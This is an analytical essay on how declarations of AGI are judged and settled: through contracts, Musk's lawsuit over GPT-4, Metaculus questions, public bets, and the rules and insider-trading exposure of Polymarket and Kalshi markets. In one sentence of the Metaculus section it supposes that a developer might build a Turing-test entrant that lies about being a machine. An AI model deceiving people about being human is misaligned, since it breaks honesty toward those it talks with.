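In September 2026, developers had little reason to fear that calling a system AGI would trigger existing regulation, though people often assume this fear is why they avoid the word. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the US government's review of models before release was voluntary and did not amount to advance approval, and that the European Union had no check before release. Neither arrangement would have stopped OpenAI from releasing a model it called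 AGI. The greater danger for a developer is that legislators believe the announcement and write stricter rules. The announcement could also make the developer easier to hold liable, because a company that has described its system as better than people at most work will find it harder to argue in court that it could not have foreseen what the system did.

When a company plans to sell shares, a precise claim to have reached AGI is riskier than a vague one. US securities law makes companies liable for materially false statements in the documents they use to sell shares, but courts tend to dismiss complaints about general optimism. A shareholder would also struggle to prove a claim false if it treated AGI as a "spiritual concept". A company about to list its shares therefore has reason to leave a testable claim of AGI out of its prospectus, even if its executives make vaguer claims on stage.

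OpenAI's Charter gives the company a reason to deny that another developer is close to AGI. OpenAI promised in it to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger, it said, might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI named no outside judge, so it decides whether a rival is that close and whether the rival's values are compatible. It can keep competing if it answers no to either question, and its revenue of about $50 billion a year gives it a strong incentive to answer no.

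Amodei's predictions at Davos might have tested the promise in OpenAI's Charter. He is chief executive of Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded with an emphasis on safety, and he was describing something close to AGI within two years. OpenAI gave no public sign that it considered this a reason to stop competing. A memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) during its restructuring requires its for-profit company to publish the Charter. This is a much lighter duty than keeping the promise, though it lets critics continue to quote it.

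### Amazon's $35 billion commitment

Amazon's investment in OpenAI may have included a payment that depended on AGI, but the public evidence is thin. The strongest is Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator on February 27, though Amazon does not mention AGI in it. An Amazon subsidiary agreed to buy $35 billion of OpenAI shares, in addition to $15 billion due on March 31. It could buy the $35 billion of shares at any time, but had to buy any that remained as soon as OpenAI either met "specified milestones" or listed its shares in the United States. The commitment would lapse at the end of 2028.

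Amazon also filed the contract itself, with some passages removed. GeekWire found that a "Mandatory Funding Event" would oblige Amazon to buy all the remaining shares within five business days, but Amazon had removed the event's definition. A notice at the top of Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026) describes the missing passages as confidential and "not material".

The link to AGI comes from the press. Two days before the filing, Sharma, in *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI*, relayed a report by The Information, which cited unnamed sources, that the $35 billion depended on OpenAI reaching an AGI milestone or going public. The companies were still negotiating, and Reuters could not confirm the report. The report was right about the amounts and the listing, which makes the AGI milestone more believable, but the negotiators could have changed the milestone before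 the filing.

The Verge and others guessed that the missing definition concerned AGI. GeekWire thought Altman had signaled otherwise when he told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." But his statement doesn't rule out a deal that pays out at AGI, so it doesn't settle what Amazon removed.

Amazon then paid the whole sum much sooner than it had to. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* reported from a July 31 filing that Amazon had invested $13.7 billion of the $35 billion in the second quarter and the other $21.3 billion after June 30. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon did not explain the payments. The first was probably voluntary, because a Mandatory Funding Event would have required Amazon to buy everything at once. The second could have been voluntary too, so it does not show that OpenAI had reached AGI or any other milestone. Amazon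 had already paid the full commitment when Brockman spoke of an AGI era five weeks later.

Even if the milestone was AGI, B was much less than $35 billion. OpenAI had to give Amazon shares for the money, so it gained only the difference between Amazon's terms and the best terms available elsewhere. If other investors would have paid 10 percent less for the same shares, B was $3.5 billion. With P still at $2 billion, OpenAI would have needed a 36 percent chance of success before a declaration was worth making.

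### Musk's request for a ruling on GPT-4

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left it, is the only person known to have asked a court to find that a particular model was AGI. In his *Complaint*, Musk (2024) asked a San Francisco court for a "judicial determination" that GPT-4, released in March 2023, was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's license. He wanted the same finding for Q*, which he believed OpenAI was developing, and for OpenAI's other next-generation language models.

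OpenAI normally benefits when people think it is close to AGI, but in the lawsuit it needed GPT-4 not to count as AGI. Musk, who had started a competing company, xAI, in 2023, stood to gain if it did. He was asking for court orders that would have made OpenAI publish its research and ended Microsoft's rights to GPT-4. In its reply to the court, OpenAI called the lawsuit "frivolous" and "incoherent", according to Fortune (2024).

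Musk accepted that the license left the decision about AGI to OpenAI's board, but argued that the board could no longer make it properly. He said Altman had picked the new directors, with Microsoft's blessing, after Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023, and that they were "ill equipped by design" to judge independently whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

No court ruled on whether GPT-4 was AGI. By October 2024 Musk was pursuing a second lawsuit, which Fortune (2024) described as a challenge to OpenAI's conversion from a nonprofit. The claims that went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026 were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers did not let either side go into detail about the risks of AGI, The Information reported. On May 18, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Their verdict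 was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal. If he wins the appeal, a court may have to consider whether OpenAI betrayed its charitable purpose, but it could probably do so without deciding whether GPT-4 was AGI.

### What a court could have used as evidence

Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI* pointed out in 2024 that nobody knew how a judge or jury would decide whether a system was AGI. Musk's evidence was mostly exam results. GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam for lawyers and the 99th on the verbal part of the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants, and had got 77 percent on an advanced exam for sommeliers. These scores are weak evidence that GPT-4 met the contract's definition, which required "a highly autonomous system" that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. None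 of the three exams measured whether GPT-4 could do the work people are paid for, or whether it could work on its own.

He also quoted Microsoft researchers, who had written that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. This was better evidence, since their employer stood to lose if the claim was accepted. But OpenAI's lawyers could have pointed to the words "yet still incomplete", and to the DeepMind grid, which placed the leading chatbots of 2023 at only the lowest level of AGI.

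A court could have obtained much more than this. It could have ordered OpenAI to hand over its internal test results, its employees' messages about what GPT-4 could do, and the minutes of any board discussions of AGI. The judge could also have appointed a neutral expert, who might have drawn a sample of jobs from official employment statistics, given the same tasks to GPT-4 and to experienced workers, and had people grade the results without knowing who had done which. If GPT-4 had outperformed the workers only on tasks that account for 30 percent of wages, it would have fallen short of "most" work on nearly any reading. If the figure had been 55 percent, the parties would have argued about whether to count wages, hours or occupations, and the judge would have had to interpret the contract before applying the test results. Musk would then have needed to show only that GPT-4 more likely than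 not met the definition, the usual standard in a civil case.

The judge might have avoided the question. Musk was not a party to Microsoft's license, which could have been reason enough to refuse his request. Because the license gave the decision to the board, the judge could also have asked only whether the directors had acted honestly and with adequate information. Courts are used to asking that, and it would not have required defining AGI.

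Courts are also slow compared with AI development. Musk sued almost a year after GPT-4's release, and his second lawsuit took until May 2026 to reach a verdict. By then OpenAI had replaced GPT-4 with much stronger models, and Microsoft's license no longer depended on AGI.

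## Forecasting questions and bets that settle AGI by a list of tests

Unlike a court, which can decide what "AGI" means after a dispute has started, forecasters and bettors have to define it beforehand so that they know what they are predicting. They have often used a list of tests. Ideally, a stranger could apply the list years later without asking its authors what they meant. The stranger would need to know which tests to run and on which system, what counts as a pass, who pays, and who decides if the result is unclear.

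### Two questions on Metaculus

Forecasters have been answering the Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* since January 2020. A user identified on the site only as Anthony wrote it and chose four conditions that he thought a typical college-educated person could easily meet. A second question, about the "first general AI system", has four harder conditions that at least some people can meet.

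Both questions require one "unified" system to meet all four conditions. A bundle of specialized programs doesn't count, so the system should be able, for example, to explain its answer to an exam question or name the objects in a video game. For the weak question, the table follows the wording in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020). For the general question, it follows the wording in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

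| Question | Condition | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Consistently pass the kind of Turing test that would earn the silver medal of the Loebner Prize | The contest no longer exists |
| Weak | Score at least 90% on a robust Winograd test, such as Winogrande | Very likely within reach of current models |
| Weak | Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT's math section from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Score reached; the limit on training data is doubtful |
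| Weak | Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with under 100 hours of play | No known qualifying result |
| General | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | No known qualifying result |
| General | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from written instructions | No known qualifying result |
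| General | Average at least 90% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects | Reached in 2024 |
| General | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, counting only the first answer | Very likely within reach, but no known qualifying score |

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, counted all of the four weak conditions as met except the Atari game, according to Blockchain News' *Metacalculus Bet Update*. He credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd test to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4, but the question requires a single system to meet every condition. Winograd tests check whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to when the answer depends on common sense. GPT-3 was also a doubtful choice for this test, since OpenAI reported that it scored about 78 percent on Winogrande, a test of this type,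 compared with 87.5 percent for GPT-4. A newer, much stronger model could probably pass both this test and the SAT, though developers now rarely publish Winogrande scores.

The limit of ten SAT exams in a model's training data was a sensible guard against memorization in 2020. Developers now train models on much of the public web, which contains far more than ten SATs, and outsiders cannot inspect the training data. Read strictly, the limit probably rules out every leading model, however good it is at math. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, ended after 2019 without anyone winning the silver medal, so somebody has to judge what would have won it. GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test with five-minute conversations, but it is unclear whether that would have been enough for the medal.

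Nobody has much reason to pay for a test of the Atari condition. At ten decisions a second, 100 hours of play comes to 3.6 million decisions. If each cost one cent (an invented price), the test would cost $36,000. A large developer could easily afford this but would gain little from it. The AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored almost 100 percent on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 with one of the two harnesses used, so it might well succeed. But those games pause until the player moves, while Montezuma's Revenge runs in real time.

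Two of the general question's conditions also require somebody to stage an event. A two-hour Turing test needs skilled judges and human competitors, and a judge could identify most chatbots by asking for something that their developers train them to refuse. To pass, a developer might have to build a version that lies about being a machine, which has little to do with general ability. Assembling the model car requires a robot, and the question's link to the kit's assembly guides already points to an archived web page.

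### Who resolves the questions, and what forecasters expect

Either question can close after a direct demonstration, or after a "confident credible statement" by a system's developers that it meets the criteria. A developer could therefore settle a question without showing anyone the results. The statement would have to address these specific criteria, so Greg Brockman's remark about "the AGI era" wouldn't count. If people dispute whether a system qualifies as weakly general, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. For the general question, a committee formed the same way can also act without waiting for a demonstration or a statement, and Metaculus's administrators judge whether a Turing test was well designed.

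On October 26, 2026, Metaculus showed a median forecast of September 3, 2027, for weakly general AI and November 8, 2030, for general AI. Forecasters put the middle half of the probability between September 23, 2026, and November 1, 2029, for weakly general AI, and between March 2028 and October 2036 for general AI. The first range could begin a month in the past because the official date will be the day somebody first publicly described the qualifying system, even if the ruling comes much later. Forecasters were in effect giving about a one in four chance that such a system was already public, although some may not have updated their forecasts.

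The two medians have moved in opposite directions. In June 2025, the Metaculus median for the weak question was February 7, 2027. It has since moved to a date about seven months later, even though AI improved greatly over that period. The general median moved earlier, from June 2033 in October 2025 to September 2032 in March 2026, and then to November 2030. This is probably because the weak forecast now depends less on what AI can do than on when somebody will run the Atari test or decide that an old result counts.

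The general question's rule has also changed. It used to require at least 75 percent in every MMLU subject as well as the 90 percent average, and Manifold still displays that version. Longterm Wiki recorded that Metaculus had removed the 75 percent minimum by March 2026. A system that scores 98 percent in 56 subjects and 50 percent in the other one averages about 97 percent, so it meets the new condition but fails the old one.

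The change may have been justified, since researchers have found many wrong answers in parts of MMLU's answer key. But people who had made forecasts under the old wording were now predicting something slightly easier. Traders on Manifold, a market that runs mainly on play money, are promised the same criteria as the Metaculus question, but their market's page displays criteria that Metaculus has dropped.

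### The Kurzweil–Kapor wager

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to Kurzweil's foundation if Kurzweil wins (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*). Kapor argued that people learn mostly from experience, much of which is never written down, so a machine that had learned by scanning a library would reveal that it wasn't human. Kurzweil replied that no set of tricks would let a machine pass a well-designed test without fully human intelligence.

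*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives a far more detailed procedure than any of the Metaculus questions. The two bettors, or their representatives, sit on a committee with a third member who holds a middle position. The committee picks three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges don't know. Each judge interviews the computer and the three foils by text for two hours each, for a total of 24 hours. Nobody has to tell the truth about themselves. Each judge then labels each of the four candidates human or machine and ranks them from least to most human. The computer passes if at least two judges label it human and its median rank is at least as high as that of two of the foils.

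A session has at least three such trials, but the published rules don't specify how many of them the computer must pass. If a computer imitates people so well that the judges can only guess, and each judge ranks the candidates at random and labels the lowest one the machine, the computer passes a trial 56 percent of the time. Over three trials, it has a 92 percent chance of passing at least one, a 59 percent chance of passing at least two, and an 18 percent chance of passing all three. The committee can choose how many passes to require when it writes the detailed rules, but by then its members may know which side each choice favors.

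The definition of a human is another gap. The judges and foils must be people whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, and the rules give "the use of an external computer" as an example of enhancement. Read literally, this would exclude almost everyone by 2029. Kurzweil and Kapor or the committee may amend the rules, but only to fix something that is inconsistent, unfair, infeasible or contrary to Turing's intent.

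Under the rules, Kurzweil or a committee member can call a session before the final one in 2029 if that person pays for it or raises the money. The Long Now Foundation, the nonprofit that administers the bet, does not have to hold more than two of these early sessions. The rules don't specify who pays for the final session.

In 2014 the organizers of a contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil found it lacking and posted a transcript of his own conversation with it, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). He expected a long period of dubious claims. His judgment is good evidence against Goostman because accepting the result would have let him claim victory.

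In September 2025, Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) showed an 85 percent chance that an AI would pass under the rules of Kurzweil's wager in time for him to win. For a separate question about a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test, the median was April 2029 and the 75th percentile December 2033, which implies a chance of less than 75 percent before 2030. The two questions had different groups of forecasters, so the gap may not come from the rules, but the tests are clearly not interchangeable despite their similar descriptions.

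### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage tried to cover aspects of intelligence beyond conversation. Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a prominent skeptic of generative AI. Brundage had recently left OpenAI, where he had advised on readiness for AGI. In December 2024 they agreed that if AI could do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, it would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

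Four of the tasks are things one might expect of ordinary adults:

- follow a new film's plot, know when to laugh, and summarize it accurately;
- reliably answer questions about a new novel, including what the author only implies;
- write engaging short biographies and obituaries without made-up facts;
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.

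Two are at the level of human experts:

- write persuasive legal briefs that cite only real cases;
- reliably produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.

The last four are at the limits of what people can do, and the first three of them allow little or no human involvement:

- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize;
- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar;
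- make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries;
- convert arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Brundage will donate $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses if AI falls short, and Marcus will donate $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses if it doesn't. At those odds, a bettor who cared only about the money would need to be at least 91 percent sure of winning to take Brundage's side. But both men promised to donate their amounts whatever happens, so the result only affects who picks the charities.

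A panel that both men accept will decide the bet. They named no judges when they announced it, and Marcus later told a reader that he isn't one. The judges may consult anyone and take months to decide. They may also count a task as done if AI could do it at modest cost, even if nobody has tried. The suggested limit is $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. This rule solves the Atari problem, since nobody has to build a system with no commercial use, but the judges must estimate what an untried system would do.

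Requiring eight tasks out of ten also makes the list more likely to stay usable. A condition can become unusable before the deadline, as the Loebner Prize did. If each condition had an independent 10 percent chance of this, all four conditions of a Metaculus question would remain usable only 66 percent of the time, while a list of ten would still have at least eight usable tasks 93 percent of the time.

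Readers of Marcus and Brundage's post found other weaknesses. One pointed out that a system can produce a single flawless legal brief by luck, and that most of the tasks don't require repeated success. Another noted that writing 10,000 lines of code can be hard or easy, depending on the language and the job. For proofs, the bettors did add a requirement that the system convert 20 papers out of 20, from different areas of math. This may be too strict, because a system that succeeds on 95 percent of papers would have only a 36 percent chance of a perfect score.

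Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, judged that by the end of 2025 AI could perhaps do the reading task but could not do any four of the ten. The following September, Marcus (2026), who is a party to the bet, wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. His count was probably too low by then, because models had become much better at reading and programming, but the judges have not ruled.

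The discovery task could be the hardest to judge. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argued that Alpöge, a mathematician, had guided the AI extensively over months. If so, the proof fails the requirement of little or no human involvement. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, is a better candidate. The AGI Society reports that an internal model produced the proof and that GPT-6 Astra then formalized and verified it. The formalization is also relevant to the task of converting proofs. The judges would still have to decide whether a mathematical proof counts as a "Nobel-caliber" scientific discovery. If they reject AI's books and screenplays, Brundage needs all eight other tasks, including the discovery task.

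### The case for a flawed rule

A system can meet every condition on a list and still not be what the people who wrote it meant by AGI. A small market, Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, put the chance of this at 76 percent for the general question. This could happen, for example, with a rigid model that passes all four tests but cannot develop new abilities. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the ten tasks look more like tests of superintelligence, so a system could do most people's jobs and still fail them.

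Flaws in a rule also spread when people copy it. The creator of Manifold's *AGI When?*, which supplies the countdown clock on Manifold's AI page, pointed traders to the Kurzweil–Kapor test and a similar test on Metaculus. Another Manifold market, on the Marcus–Brundage bet, began with terms from an earlier stage of Marcus and Brundage's discussion. A commenter on their post pointed this out and got the reply "I'm updating it!", but anyone who had already traded had bet on the earlier terms.

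People who defend fixed lists can accept all this. Taylor argues that as "AGI" becomes less useful as a term, it becomes more important to state predictions concretely. Someone who chooses a definition after seeing a system already knows whether the system meets it. Marcus and Brundage wrote their tasks 20 months before GPT-6 Astra came out, so they cannot have designed the tasks to exclude it.

This protection is complete only if people commit beforehand to using one list, since otherwise they can switch to another. Forrester complains that Marcus had helped develop a different definition of AGI but used the ten tasks to answer Jensen Huang's claim that AGI had arrived.

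Some bettors have managed without a list of tests. In 2025, Tamay Besiroglu bet the mathematician Daniel Litt that within five years AI would be able to write number theory papers good enough for a top journal, at a cost of at most $100,000 per paper. Litt conceded by August 2026, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*. His concession is better evidence than most panels could provide, because it went against his own interest. Two other people made a $1,000 bet that depends on whether Litt says, at the end of 2030, that AI has produced any interesting math research. These arrangements work among people who value their reputation for honesty more than the stake. Microsoft and OpenAI could not have relied on the loser to concede, because billions of dollars a year were at issue.

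For forecasts, the defenders of fixed lists are mostly right. A fixed list with known faults is better than an open judgment, provided the list states from the start what happens if a test disappears. For its Winograd condition, the Metaculus question on weak AGI allows any "comparable data set" on which people score at least 90 percent, but it has no equally precise substitute for the Loebner Prize.

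## Prediction markets that settle on a company's announcement

A prediction market can settle on whether a company announces that it has built AGI, rather than on what the AI can do. Somebody then only has to check what the company said, so the market doesn't depend on a test or prize that may not exist. On Polymarket and Kalshi, the two largest prediction markets, a "Yes" share in such a question pays $1 if the announcement comes in time and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 12 cents therefore implies a chance of roughly 12 percent.

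### The wording and the prices

Polymarket's market "OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027" pays if OpenAI or "an official representative" announces by December 31, 2026, that it has created an AGI. The primary source is official information from OpenAI or its representative, but "a consensus of credible reporting will also be used". ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026) gave this rule a C for clarity, partly because it allows several sources and doesn't specify which one prevails if they conflict. On June 3, 2026, the price was 12 cents. Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trades, showed 504 traders that month and a total volume of $78,000, which is small for a market about such a well-known company.

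Kalshi has had a similar contract since January 2024. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, lists it in *Designated Contract Market Products* (2024) as a question about whether OpenAI will "claim to have achieved AGI". Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet that offers Kalshi's contracts, titles it *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, although the rule beneath requires only that OpenAI "announces that they have attained AGI". Someone who read only the title would think they were betting on when OpenAI will achieve AGI. In early April 2026, prices implied a 15 percent chance of an announcement before 2027, 26 percent before 2028 and 44 percent before 2030.

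A second Kalshi contract covers every company and is much stricter about wording. According to Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, a company must officially announce, in explicit terms, that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. "AGI-like", "AGI-level", "near-AGI" and "toward AGI" don't count. Undated prices on that page put the chance at 64 percent before 2029 and 73 percent before 2031. They are probably so high because almost any company qualifies. A private company is eligible if outsiders can verify its identity and at least two of the listed news organizations have covered its business, so a startup looking for publicity could settle the market.

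Even this wording leaves some room for argument. Nvidia's Jensen Huang used an approved verb when he said "We've achieved AGI", but his statement would satisfy the rule only if "we" meant his company, and it could also have meant the AI industry or humanity.

Around the end of 2025, The Information reported odds of 11 to 15 percent on the two platforms that OpenAI would announce AGI the following year. The price was still in that range in June 2026, although OpenAI had by then lost its contractual reason to declare AGI.

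### How Polymarket settles a question

Polymarket leaves disputed answers to UMA, a blockchain-based system for settling questions of fact. UMA's procedure is called an "optimistic oracle" because it accepts an answer unless somebody objects. The amounts and times below were typical in 2025.

1. A proposer submits an answer and puts up a bond, typically $750. In this market only proposers on an approved list can do so, according to ClearMarket.
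2. For two hours, anyone can dispute the answer by putting up an equal bond. If nobody does, the answer is final.
3. After a first dispute, a proposer normally submits a fresh answer. If somebody disputes that one as well, the question goes to people who hold UMA's digital token.
4. Token holders who have locked up ("staked") their tokens vote in secret for about a day and reveal their votes over the next. Each staked token carries one vote. The winner of the dispute recovers the bond and gets half of the loser's.

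Voters can answer Yes, No, an even split, or "too early". Before the deadline they have no reason to choose No, because OpenAI might still make an announcement. A failed attempt to settle on Yes therefore leaves the market open, and someone can propose Yes again after another ambiguous remark from OpenAI.

UMA lets voters hold positions in the market they are deciding, but voters in the minority lose a small part of their stake to the majority. This penalty makes it costly for one trader to vote for an absurd answer. But it also rewards voters for predicting how others will vote, and on a question that could reasonably go either way, a few large token holders with their own bets may be able to decide the result.

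A dispute is expensive relative to the bets in such a small market. Suppose a trader holds 2,000 Yes shares, bought for $240 at 12 cents each, and a proposer answers No after the deadline. If the trader disputes the answer and wins the vote, the shares pay $2,000 and the trader also receives $375 from the other side's bond. Losing the vote costs $750. The trader should dispute if the chance of winning is above 750 / (2,375 + 750), or 24 percent, by the formula used earlier for OpenAI and Microsoft. With only 200 shares, the trader would need a chance of about 57 percent.

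### How Kalshi settles a question

Kalshi normally settles a market without a vote. It reads its own rule, checks the sources the rule names, and pays. In another of its AI contracts, Kalshi promises to move the closing date forward if the event happens early and to settle no later than the following day, though it may first open a review of the outcome "at its sole discretion". If missing data or some other problem makes the outcome impossible to determine, Kalshi divides the money between the two sides in whatever way it finds fair, under a rule it amended in late 2024.

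Kalshi earns fees from both sides of a market, so it has less reason than a UMA token holder to favor one. Its rulebook also has a rule on voting by board and committee members who have a stake in the outcome. Kalshi adapted the rule from a CFTC regulation that generally requires members to step aside from major decisions in which they have a direct and substantial financial interest. UMA's token holders face no such requirement.

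The CFTC supervises Kalshi but does not decide which side of a contract wins. Its record lists the OpenAI contract as "certified", meaning Kalshi attested that the contract complied with the law and could then offer it without the agency's approval. The agency can still object to a whole type of contract. Its June proposal, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), would specify more closely which types it may find contrary to the public interest. The law's existing list includes war, terrorism, assassination and gaming, and a corporate announcement doesn't obviously fit any of these.

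### Did OpenAI's president announce AGI?

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the company's briefing on GPT-6 Astra, "Welcome to the AGI era." His role and the setting clearly made him an official representative under Polymarket's rule, but it is much less clear whether he announced that OpenAI had created AGI.

Journalists described the same briefing differently. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. The words Fried quoted were weaker: "I think it might be about this model." *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) attributed to the company itself the view that Astra "likely marks the onset" of AGI. Constantin's headline stated without qualification that Brockman says AGI has arrived. A trader holding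 Yes shares could cite Constantin and a trader holding No shares could cite Fried, so there was hardly a "consensus of credible reporting".

The official source supports No. According to the report that Siegler quotes, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and did not say yes when a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, so it probably was not one. Slightly different market wording would still have changed the answer. For example, a play-money market from the previous year, *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?*, took its question from a podcast prediction and counted a claim by any top executive, with Brockman named as an example.

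| Market | What it requires | Likeliest reading of Brockman's remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, OpenAI before 2027 | OpenAI or its representative announces that it has created AGI | No, but a dispute would be reasonable |
| Kalshi, OpenAI only | OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI, verified from OpenAI | No, unless OpenAI itself published a plainer statement |
| Kalshi, any company | An official announcement explicitly stating that the company has achieved AGI | No, because a personal belief is not an official announcement |
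| Play-money market for 2025 | The company or a top executive claims to have achieved AGI | Yes, had he spoken a year earlier |

Kalshi's list of sources for the any-company contract includes Axios, which published Fried's article, but not VentureBeat or The Next Web, where Franzen and Constantin wrote. Constantin's headline could therefore help a Yes trader on Polymarket but not on Kalshi.

A remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is a partial precedent. In late 2025 he said in passing on a podcast that "we built AGI", which is closer to the required wording than anything Brockman is quoted as saying. Kalshi's OpenAI contract was still trading at 15 percent the following April, so Kalshi had evidently not treated the remark as an announcement.

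ClearMarket's and Struct's June figures predate the briefing, so they can't show whether traders took it more seriously. Polymarket's deadline is the end of 2026. Unless a Yes had already become final, OpenAI had 26 days left on December 5 to make a clearer statement, and the market couldn't settle on No until the deadline had passed.

### The Super Bowl dispute

In February 2026, Polymarket and Kalshi reached different answers on whether the rapper Cardi B had performed at the Super Bowl, which millions of people had watched on television. Traders had bet about $57 million on the question, $47.3 million of it on Kalshi, according to the law firm Steptoe. Cardi B appeared briefly during Bad Bunny's halftime show, dancing and mouthing the lyrics, but she had no microphone and did not audibly sing.

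Polymarket settled on Yes. Kalshi's rule excluded dancing or appearing on stage without singing or playing an instrument, but Kalshi found it unclear whether she had sung. It froze trading and paid at the last price, 26 cents for each Yes share and 74 cents for each No share. One trader who had bet on Yes complained to the CFTC and asked for about $3,700. The agency pointed out that exchanges run their markets under their own rulebooks.

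People who use both platforms to reduce their risk can lose heavily from such a split. A trader who had bought 100 Yes shares on Kalshi and 100 No shares on Polymarket, expecting exactly one set to pay $100, would have received $26 from Kalshi and nothing from Polymarket. Someone with the opposite pair would have received $174.

Kalshi settled the market at the last price before the freeze, a price that reflected what traders thought Kalshi would decide. If traders expect this to happen again, anyone who can push the price just before a freeze can change the payout. Pushing the price is easier in thinly traded markets like the ones on AGI.

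A recording would show what a company's executive said, so disputes over an AGI market would probably be about whether words like "I think" or "might" made the statement an opinion rather than an announcement. Steptoe recommends that exchanges test a contract against borderline cases before trading starts. For example, an AGI contract could state whether a podcast remark counts and whether an executive's personal statements count as the company's.

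### Trading on inside knowledge

When a prediction market settles on OpenAI's announcement of AGI, an OpenAI executive can trigger the payout with one sentence, whereas people who bet on rainfall cannot affect the weather. University of Nebraska-Lincoln's *From corn prices to football games* draws a similar contrast between a farmer, who cannot determine the national crop alone, and an athlete who bets on a game they play in. The athlete has to play differently to change the result, but an executive could change the result of a market with a year-end deadline by announcing AGI on December 31 instead of January 2, without any change in the technology.

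An insider who holds shares in "No" could sway the outcome even more easily. A speechwriter could replace "we have achieved AGI" with "we are entering the AGI era" and cite caution, and investigators would find it hard to prove another motive.

A person who managed to buy 10,000 Yes shares on Polymarket at 12 cents in June would have made $8,800 from an announcement, but Struct put the market's liquidity at only $9,139, so a much larger purchase would have quickly pushed up the price. That profit is far too small to explain what OpenAI's president says in public, though it might tempt a junior employee who has seen a draft press release. Betting on model releases is more tempting, since bets on one OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million when The Information reported that companies were rushing to stop staff from betting on confidential information.

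Kalshi bars three groups from trading a contract: employees of its source organization, people with material non-public information about it, and anyone able to influence the outcome. OpenAI is the source for the OpenAI-only contract, so the ban covers all its employees, even those who don't know its plans. For the any-company contract, the ban also covers staff at the listed news organizations, who might learn of an announcement under embargo. A Microsoft or Amazon employee who had heard from OpenAI about an upcoming announcement would fall into the second group.

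US law prohibits less than Kalshi's ban does. The CFTC's antifraud rule mainly reaches people who deceive others or who trade on information in breach of a duty, such as an employee's duty to an employer. Derivatives law has traditionally let businesses trade on knowledge of their own plans, as a grain company does when it hedges a planned sale. A company that bets on its own announcement therefore might not break the antifraud rule unless it manipulates the market. Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* describes insiders' participation as controversial and cites a CFTC staff advisory from February 25, 2026, on the agency's power to enforce the law in these markets.

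Enforcement depends on identifying the traders. The University of Nebraska-Lincoln cites a Reuters report that Kalshi had flagged hundreds of suspicious trades. Anyone can see the trades on Polymarket, but Struct's list identifies traders only by pseudonym and wallet address.

### What the price measures

Even if nobody cheats, the price combines the chance that OpenAI will build AGI and announce it with the chance that it will announce AGI without having built it. Suppose traders see a 30 percent chance that OpenAI builds AGI by the deadline, a one-in-three chance that it announces AGI if it has built it, and a 3 percent chance that it announces AGI if it hasn't. A Yes share is then worth about 12 cents. It is also worth about 12 cents if traders put those three chances at 5, 80 and 8 percent. Nobody could tell the two cases apart from the price, though the chance of AGI is six times as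 high in the first.

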